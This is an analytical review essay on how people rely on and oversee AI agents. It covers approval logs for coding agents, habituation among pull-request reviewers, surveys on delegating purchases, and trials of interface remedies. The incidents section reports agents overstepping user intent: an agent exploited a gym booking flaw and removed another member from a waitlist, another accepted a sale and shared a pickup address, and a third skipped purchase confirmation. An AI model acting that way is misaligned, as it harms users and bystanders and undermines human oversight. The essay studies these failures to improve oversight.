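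The experienced users were also unusually active. The comparison covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably given up long before that. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect these users leaving, rather than anyone changing their mind. Automatic approval was also off by default, and some people may have wanted it from the start but taken a while to switch it on.

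Claude Code's use by Anthropic staff hints that greater reliance was justified. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

Claude Code also contributes to supervision by asking users questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Users who turn on automatic approval may be relying on these questions, which works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

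### Why people approve commands but reject plans

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automatic safety check as the default in Claude Code on several plans. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

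Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without looking at them, but the rate alone can't show this. If 3 of every 100 commands are harmful, a reviewer who stops exactly those three has the same approval rate as one who rejects three at random and usually misses all the harmful ones.

The contrast with plans is more informative because both figures come from the same product. A user can compare the actions proposed in a plan with what they want, but a command is often hard to read. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist who tested Claude Code says he often didn't understand the commands it proposed or the reasons for them. The permission requests soon became annoying, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

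People may also care less about individual commands, since those who leave the method to the agent have little reason to study each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

A 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they reject the right ones. A user might reject a sound plan because they changed their mind, or approve a flawed one. In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, about 87% of participants trusted a plan whether it was good or flawed. However, those participants were working on assigned errands, which they knew less well than programmers know their own projects. Trials of remedies can test whether having users approve plans makes their reliance more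 appropriate.

The wording of a request would matter to the traveller too. "Allow payment of €95?" tells her nothing about the layover.

### The planted command

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

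Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. The 5% figure is close to the 3% rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind. Although testers and ordinary users differ, testers who had clicked through 50 requests seem to have treated a dangerous command much like any other.

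The drop is consistent with habituation, in which people scrutinize requests less as similar ones repeat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The testers who had reached 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. The comparison is reliable only if the command's timing was random, which Anthropic doesn't state.

It is unclear whether real users would do better. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure also doesn't measure how well they recognised danger, since that depends on how many harmless commands they rejected as well.

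Anthropic's data from real sessions have different weaknesses. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions it examined from May and June 2026, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. All the sessions examined came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and its safety systems had already flagged them for review, so the 6.3% is a poor guide to ordinary sessions. An AI model graded the sessions. Anthropic also used all of these figures to defend a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

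The August announcement seems less favourable to users than the February study, which described experienced users as active monitors. Both could be true, because the tester experiment concerned people approving one action at a time, while the February study emphasised people who watch and interrupt. Neither shows how many dangerous commands a person watching an automatic session would catch.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

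On GitHub, where programmers share and develop code, an AI agent can propose a change by submitting a pull request. A human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

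The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5-point difference is between the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

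Reviewers apparently did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. However, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same agent reviews, reports no directional change in approval of human-written code. That still counts against general leniency, but it makes the fall less certain than the first paper suggests.

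The follow-up also weakens the case that reviewers had stopped paying attention. They wrote fewer comments, but their comments did not become shorter, less technical or less likely to ask for something specific. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

Even the fall in the number of comments could be partly a by-product of the rise in approvals, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. In the extreme case where approvals never carry inline comments, the 72.1% of early reviews that weren't approvals would have averaged 1.01 ÷ 0.721 = 1.40 comments each. If that average stayed the same while non-approvals shrank to 57.6% of reviews, the overall figure would fall to 0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. If approvals averaged half a comment each, the rise in approvals would account for about half of the fall.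 Comparing comments on approved and unapproved changes separately would show how much scrutiny declined.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This time includes waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read the code more carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues think a growing backlog may be the cause.

### Whether better agents could justify the approvals

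The rise in approvals from 28% to 42% would be appropriate if the share of sound pull requests had risen by the same amount and reviewers approved exactly those. But approvals would also rise to 42% if the share of sound requests stayed at 28% and reviewers, while still approving all of those, began approving 14 bad ones in every 100 requests.

Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since developers updated all four main agents during 2025. The researchers tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, because better agents would raise approvals for everyone over time. Experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. Pull requests had also not become smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation.

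These checks help, but reviewers gain experience over time, so it is difficult to separate the effect of experience from that of the date for any one person. Experience can also improve the code itself, since a reviewer who assigns tasks to the agent may learn which ones it handles well and how to describe them. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions is consistent with this. Sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time when users showed little grasp of the task, compared with 28% to 33% when users were rated intermediate or better.

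In the same analysis, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Agents may have improved, but people were also using Claude Code more for documents and data, which would lower the share of repair work even if the code were no better.

Counting the defects found after approval would be a better test. If the rate of defects in approved code held steady or fell as approvals rose, reviewers were probably right to relax. Neither paper measured defects. Habituation remains plausible, especially given the tester experiment, but the GitHub records aren't enough to distinguish it from trust that the agents had earned.

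### What people hand to a web agent

Programmers can run code and see whether it works. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, describes software as a domain where AI output is comparatively easy to verify. It is harder to verify that an errand suited the person who delegated it, and records of errands contain less information about supervision.

The largest set of records comes from Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent can send emails, book flights and make purchases. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of millions of anonymised requests from July to October 2025. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity. They counted a request as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, which excludes ordinary searches.

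To see what people delegated, the researchers classified all the agentic requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users. About 55% were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Productivity, such as editing documents and managing accounts, was the biggest topic at 36%. Learning made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The five most common tasks included searching for products but not buying them.

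Travel's share of requests fell over time, perhaps because people disliked the bookings, the summer holidays ended, or users found other things for the agent to do. The counts are consistent with each of these explanations.

The users were also far from typical. People with access on the first day were only 4.3% of Comet's users but made 18.9% of the agentic requests. The Indian Express points out that such records can't show why people were comfortable delegating a task, or which tasks they refused to delegate. Researchers can ask people about both in surveys.

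Yang and colleagues studied who used Comet's agent, how much and for what. They did not study whether users checked its work, and Comet's design would have made that difficult. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet runs on its own once a user has started it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Comet therefore produces few approvals or rejections to count. If a traveller asked it to book a flight, the records would show one travel request whether the traveller examined every leg or never looked at the result.

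### Agents that went further than their users wanted

Individual incidents can show what the user had in mind, which usage figures leave out. In August 2026, news outlets reported an incident that Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, had described earlier that year. He had asked an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate other programs, and used Anthropic's Claude. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes weeks before bookings opened.

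Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, and in doing so removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird asked the agent to move him up, which is an instruction rather than a question. In either account, he did not ask it to remove anyone. The agent correctly inferred that he wanted a higher place but ignored an unstated limit on how it should get him one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, calls this kind of failure "specification gaming", in which an agent technically meets a goal through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. The agency advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and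 approve what they do.

In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Meta's agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that the agent accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, but he had thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said it had not breached any privacy controls, but promised to make the permission request clearer.

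InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) reports the case closest to the Lisbon ticket. A shopper who had returned a swimsuit only wanted help finding a replacement. She expected to look at some options, but her agent ordered one, paid for it out of the refund and skipped the usual confirmation.

These stories can't show how often agents overstep. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, collects 44 cases, but nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many similar cases never became known. All three users here noticed what had happened because the results were obvious: a person missing from a list, a sold keyboard and an unwanted order. Newspapers are much less likely to report a booking that the user merely likes less than another.

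### Why reliance in the logs is not trust

Logs are good evidence of reliance because they record what people accept from an agent when their own work is at stake, not what they say they would accept. But people with very different attitudes toward an agent can respond to it with the same click.

Robb expected the agent to ask him first, but a researcher who saw only his "Always" in a log would count it as a high degree of trust. The journalist gave Claude Code blanket permission because the requests were tiresome and hard to follow. A programmer may approve a command despite doubting it, because an earlier version of the code is easy to restore. Another may approve because the agent has earned their trust. All four would raise the approval rate equally, but only the last fits the idea of learned trust.

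Approval records can also make users look careless when they approve actions without checking them but plan to inspect the finished work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways in which people oversee agents: auditing the results afterwards, monitoring the agent live and steering it as it works. An approval log doesn't record an audit done elsewhere, such as when the user compares fares on an airline's website.

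More detailed logs could narrow the gap. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, records the information each party saw. Such a record could show whether the traveller's confirmation request mentioned the seven-hour stop. If it didn't, her approval gives no evidence about whether she would accept one. If it did, a researcher would still need to know whether she read it, whether she trusted the assistant's choice, and whether she would have paid €40 more to fly direct.

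## Surveys, interviews and studies in people's homes

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people for reasons that logs don't record, and to ask about assistants those people have never used. The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Polls on letting AI buy things

The marketing agency Croud (2026) reports that 69% of US consumers are open to AI buying something for them without their explicit approval. In a poll by the marketing software company Zeta, reported by the payments news site The Paypers, only 9% of US adults who shop with AI would let it buy holiday gifts without reviewing each one. The second figure is much lower, although people who already shop with AI might be expected to be more willing than consumers in general.

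Croud's 69% includes anyone who would allow such purchases in at least one product category. The research firm Gartner (2026) looked at categories separately and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any one of them, even household supplies. Counting everyone who accepts at least one category can give a much higher figure. Suppose a poll lists ten categories, 11% of people accept each one, and their answers for different categories are unrelated. Then 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%, accept at least one.

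In that example, only about 9% would let AI buy in three or more categories, but half of Croud's respondents were comfortable with AI buying in at least three, according to ConsumerAffairs. The difference in counting therefore explains only part of the gap. Wording may explain some of the rest, since a shopper might let AI reorder the usual detergent but not choose which detergent to buy.

PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart* reports that 44% of US consumers would trust an AI agent to pick out gifts. That figure could depend on the question's wording, because someone who lets an agent pick a gift may still expect to see it before paying.

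| Poll | Sample | What AI would do | Stakes and reversibility | Share willing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croud | About 2,000 US consumers | Buy without explicit approval in at least one category | Respondents can think of the safest category, such as groceries | 69% |
| PYMNTS | US consumers | Pick out gifts | The buyer may still be able to reject the choice | 44% |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers | Make the purchase decision | Low stakes, such as personal care products | At most 11% |
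| Zeta | 2,000 US adults who shop with AI | Buy gifts within a budget, without review of each | The budget limits the loss, but a bad gift may reach someone else first | 9% |

Zeta's headline figure leaves out another 50% of respondents who would let AI buy gifts if they approved each purchase first. Including them, 59% would let it buy in some form. In the same poll, 92% said they were confident in AI's shopping recommendations. In a different Zeta poll, 43% of parents would let AI shop within a set budget, according to PPC Land.

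Most of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Croud helps brands appear in AI recommendations, Zeta Global sells AI marketing software, and Gartner advises companies on technology and marketing. In a YouGov poll run with the payments company Visa, 42% of 1,000 Americans said they were likely to let an AI agent shop for them. ConsumerAffairs notes that Croud's press release did not include detailed field dates or a margin of error.

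Organisations with less to sell have found more reluctance. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that between 56% and 74% of Americans were uncomfortable with each of five ways AI agents could handle people's finances. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 74% accepted a role for AI in weather forecasting, but people were wary of handing over decisions tied to values or relationships, which can matter much more than a personal choice such as a layover.

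### A survey of 45 everyday tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, used the same questions to compare 45 tasks from nine areas of life. Each of 289 US adults rated nine tasks, one from each area. They said how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

Travel scored highest, with an average of 2.40, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest, with 1.51. People wanted AI to do the whole job in 21% of travel ratings and none of it in 10%. But the median one-off price they would pay for a travel task was $5, compared with $10 across all tasks.

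People who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for other answers such as expected savings. This figure combines differences between people with differences within a person, such as trusting AI with flights but not with emotional support. The experiments on visible errors suggest that the link between trust and desired automation can differ a great deal between these two cases.

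Respondents were also judging an imaginary AI that could do the entire task, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would use an assistant that gets the dates right but the layover wrong. All of them had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so they were probably more willing to let AI do the task than the average American.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written comments that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. One person wanted AI to arrange an appointment but ask for approval before confirming it. However, only 8.8% of the usable comments explicitly asked for review, approval or a similar form of control. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked AI to carry out the task, and some asked for both.

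The 8.8% probably understates how many people want the final say, because the survey asked how AI should do the task, and some respondents may have assumed they would have final approval. When the payments company NMI asked directly, 70% of consumers said it was important to be able to review or override a decision before a purchase. That figure may be too high, since people give up nothing by agreeing with such a statement.

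### Whether people who trust AI check it less

Lee and See's account implies that people check a machine less when they trust it more. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no sign of this among 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01. About 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it.

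The result is less certain than the title suggests. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which pushes any correlation upwards. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so users with more trust may still check somewhat less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each. Yazan and colleagues, who recorded what people looked up, did find that people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

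About 67% of Pyae's participants preferred to confirm a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. This preference did not seem to reflect distrust, since participants with more trust were, if anything, slightly keener to confirm (a correlation of 0.19). The traveller with the Lisbon ticket might therefore trust her assistant and still want to see the flight before it is booked.

How often people check an assistant's output also depends on what they can check. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always checked facts, but only 37% said they always checked creative ideas. The traveller can look up a departure time on a website, but she can't look up whether the assistant guessed correctly about her willingness to accept a seven-hour stop.

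In another study, some people were ready to trust an AI system's unchecked work after using it for about 15 minutes. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, had 63 people use a system that finds and summarises research papers and makes users approve its work at several stages. Afterwards, 22 people (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 19 rated it at 1 or 2.

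Islam and colleagues infer from the high ratings that about a third of participants would leave unchecked text as it is, but the question measured trust, not what people would do with a review that carried their name. Participants who trusted unchecked output more also expected to save more time (a correlation of 0.30). Nobody had completed a full review, so both answers may partly reflect general optimism about AI.

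### What people know about the conclusions an assistant stores

Users can check an inference only if they know it exists. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people in China for *Ghost of the past*, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Thirty had not noticed when the chatbot added something to its memory, and 35 had never opened the panel that lists what it has stored. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, and the paper does not report any of them going through the list and correcting it.

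After the researchers explained how memory works, all the participants wanted more control over it. Privacy was a reason for 35 of them and accuracy for only 14. They often wanted to delete health and academic information but keep their preferences, which seemed less sensitive. A user who reviews the list could therefore leave a wrong conclusion about layovers in place because it looks harmless.

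The participants' average age was under 23. OpenAI has since replaced the memory system they used with one that works in the background, so users may find it harder to notice when it stores a conclusion about them.

In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), 18 people in China explained how they thought memory worked. Some believed it lasted for only one conversation, and others believed their chats went into the model's training data. Someone who believes that memory ends with each chat has no reason to suspect that last year's bookings affect what an assistant chooses today. One participant complained that ChatGPT showed when it updated its memory but not which memories it used in an answer. Several wanted to be able to see and delete what the system had inferred about them.

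In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a tool to draw inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who rated 215 of them. The users were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Users rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate. This is weak evidence that they were right, because many people also accepted random readings of their mood. The ratings also covered only a selected set of conclusions. Participants chose half of them because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they seemed sensitive.

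In one error, much like the traveller's problem, the tool mistook a single request for a lasting habit, and the user wanted to reply that she had only asked once. She could object because the tool showed her its conclusion in words.

Comfort also depended on who would use a conclusion and what for. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use the conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools would use it to take actions. In the last case, unlike the first, a different company is involved and the system acts instead of talking. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about an AI company that acts on its own inferences, which is the traveller's situation.

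### Learning thermostats and electricity tariffs

People have lived for years with simpler devices that act on inferred preferences. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 people, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that about one in ten US adults has a thermostat with AI features.

In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, which builds a heating schedule from the temperatures people set and senses whether anyone is home. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. Participants liked the device overall but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. The Nest could detect what people did but not why. Someone who turns up the heat for a visiting grandparent, for example, may not want the same temperature next week.

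Participants also struggled to understand how the Nest worked, and some developed workarounds for its shortcomings. Unlike the traveller, a person in a cold room knows that the temperature is wrong and can turn the dial, but participants could not always tell what the device would learn from the correction.

In a 2014 field trial with ten participants, Alan and colleagues tested an agent that could choose electricity tariffs. The system monitored each home's electricity use, and people had to pick a tariff without knowing exactly how much power they would need or what it would cost. They could decide themselves or delegate the choice to the agent in different ways. A 2016 article by the same group describes two field studies of such agents. Users could switch at any time between receiving suggestions, sharing the decision and leaving it entirely to the agent.

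People tended towards full delegation, but being able to change the setting helped keep them involved. They also took responsibility when the agent's choices turned out badly. If users blame their own settings, a bad choice by the agent may do little to lower their trust in it. By contrast, 62% of respondents in NMI's poll said they would blame the AI provider if AI bought something before they were ready. But that question described a hypothetical agent acting too soon, whereas the households had chosen how much to delegate.

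A tariff agent is also easier to judge than a travel assistant. It has to predict a household's electricity use, and the meter later shows whether the prediction was right. A user who wants only the lowest bill can work out how much a bad choice cost her.

### Regret after an agent acts

Users may object to an agent's action even when they think it did the job well. In Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents. They rated each task from 1 to 5:

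| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students mentioned this in their comments. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret letting the agent act even though they accept the quality of its work. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for review.

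Poor quality may explain part of the reaction, because the email also had the lowest success rating. It is less likely to explain the demand for approval, which was far higher than for any other task. The researchers suggest that people want control over actions they cannot undo and that others will see. Checking an assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student.

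Students trusted the agent most in the internship task and seldom wanted it to ask first, even though that task involved the most personal judgement. They had stated their priorities in the scenario and could ignore the recommendation. Similarly, a traveller might welcome a suggested flight through Frankfurt but want to approve the purchase. Seeing the ticket beforehand would address her regret at not having been asked, but she would catch the wrong guess about layovers only if she noticed the stop and considered whether she minded it.

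Students also disliked unexpected side effects. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, although the schedule itself was useful.

### Why people's answers differ from their actions

Far more people say they would let AI buy things for them than have bought anything through it. In the US, 11% of shoppers have completed a purchase through AI, according to The Paypers' account of NMI's research. That figure may include purchases that shoppers approved themselves.

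Some people may be willing to let AI shop for them but have no suitable service. Target, for example, has shoppers confirm purchases made through AI. Others may like the idea until they have to share personal details. In Zeta's gift poll, 77% would not give an AI agent their card details and address. People answering a survey question about AI buying groceries can imagine an agent that works, and they risk no money by saying yes.

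Most people say they want to approve an agent's actions, but records of coding agents suggest that once people use an agent, they may scrutinize its requests less as the requests repeat. A confirmation step may therefore satisfy the preference people express without getting them to check anything.

People's general attitudes toward AI are also a poor guide to how much they use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 used AI more than older adults but were also more likely to expect it to harm them and society. They may find a chatbot useful for an essay while worrying about jobs or privacy.

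People can also rely on an assistant without deciding to. The 30 people who had not noticed ChatGPT adding to its memory could still receive answers based on that memory. A poll question about whether people would let AI act on its conclusions about them presents this as a future choice, but AI may already be doing so for some of them.

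## Trials of ways to match reliance to accuracy

Most people say they want an approval step, but it makes their reliance more appropriate only if it leads them to reject more bad actions than good ones. Researchers have tested many design changes by this standard, mostly on tasks with a known answer.

### Accuracy figures, confidence and explanations

Early remedies gave people more information about the system. Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* reviews experiments that tested them. Stating a system's accuracy changes how much people rely on it overall, but doesn't help them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Showing its confidence in each output works better, because people rely more on high-confidence outputs. The benefit is small if the system's confidence is low in the same cases the person is unsure about, which is common. Explanations of what the system based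 its output on can increase over-reliance, because people often lack the motivation or ability to find the errors in them.

Results for language models are similar. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources they could check reduced over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The trial tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

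Ventura and colleagues tried warning people about a model's limits before they judged its predictions about skin lesions. They showed some participants that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. The warning had small and inconsistent effects on calibration. What people were told beforehand explained about 3% of the variance in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the set of predictions they happened to see explained about 31%.

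### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to wait, ask for the suggestion or give their own answer first.

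When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with forcing and 8% without. People who had no AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong picks.

Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the questions (57% compared with 56%). The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse on those questions, at about 67% compared with 72%. People with forcing also found the system more complex. A traveller who delegates a booking to save time would probably object to working out her own answer first.

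### Explanations timed to the user's trust

An assistant could interrupt people only when they are likely to judge its advice badly. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

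Trust affected what people did on the next problem when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The correlation between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This isn't comparable to the average of 0.15 that Patton found across people, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions at each trust level before correlating them, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

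In the next trials, the AI gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Inappropriate reliance was measured as the rate of over-reliance plus the rate of under-reliance. Supporting reasons cut this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-reasons cut it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements.

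Reasons were less useful when the AI gave them every time. Constant supporting reasons even lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing them.

They repeated the trial with a real language model, Llama 3.1, answering the science questions. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. If any of the ten attempts had reached the other answer, the system could use that reasoning as the counter-explanation. These results cover questions on which the person and the model first disagreed:

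| User's trust | Outcome | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Rejected a right answer | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Accepted a wrong answer | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Ended with the right answer | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Simply making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had little effect.

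The results are promising, but the percentages make them look more certain than they are. An explanation can change someone's later trust, so the low-trust cases in one group may involve different people and problems from those in another. A few distrustful people could also account for most of these cases. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged by person instead, the trends were similar, but most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases to include.

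The system did not have to estimate trust in these trials, because people reported it. Srinivasan and Thomason separately tested five ways of estimating it from the record of each session. One method updates the estimate after every problem:

new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how fast the estimate changes. If *r* is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, a right answer raises it to 0.3 and a wrong one then lowers it to −0.09.

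None of the methods worked well. The best correlated at 0.51 with the trust new users reported. No method scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting moments of high or low trust. A method with that score might miss half of those moments and be wrong half the time when it reports one. This formula also requires data on whether the AI was right, which a travel assistant doesn't have for its guess about layovers.

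### Adapting help to people who over-rely

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, adapted the AI assistance to people's behaviour instead of their trust. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as they could, solving a logic puzzle to find the right medicine for each. On some puzzles, called "probe questions", the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong.

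In the first experiment, with 147 people, two probes were enough to sort participants into more and less over-reliant halves with 92% accuracy. That figure may be inflated, because the measure of over-reliance being predicted seems to have included the two probes.

Personality questionnaires did not improve this accuracy. In the first experiment, over-reliant people were less open to experience and enjoyed thinking less, but neither link was statistically significant in the second experiment, which had 526 people. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that over-reliance depends on the task and perhaps on how someone feels that day. If so, a company can't use a sign-up questionnaire to identify the users who need help.

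In the second experiment, the system adapted after two probes. It mostly showed over-reliant people the AI's suggestion when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. The table gives people's accuracy minus the AI's own, in percentage points:

| Type of help | Over-reliant people | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted to the person | +3 | +5 |
| Adapted to the opposite group | −3 | +8 |
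| AI's suggestion always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Adapting the help benefited the over-reliant group. The differences for the other participants, and for everyone combined, could be due to chance. The other participants also spent more time per puzzle with adapted help (51 seconds) than when they always saw the suggestion first (44 seconds).

The benefit depended on the researchers treating the AI as uncertain exactly when its suggestion was wrong, which let the system hide bad suggestions without hiding any good ones. That assumption is unrealistic, because an assistant that misreads a traveller's past fares may have high confidence in a wrong suggestion.

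### Asking before acting

The most direct alternative to inferring a preference is to ask about it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. Each decision had fixed requirements and left some preferences open. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. For each person, one reply met every requirement and two replies each broke one requirement.

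| | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

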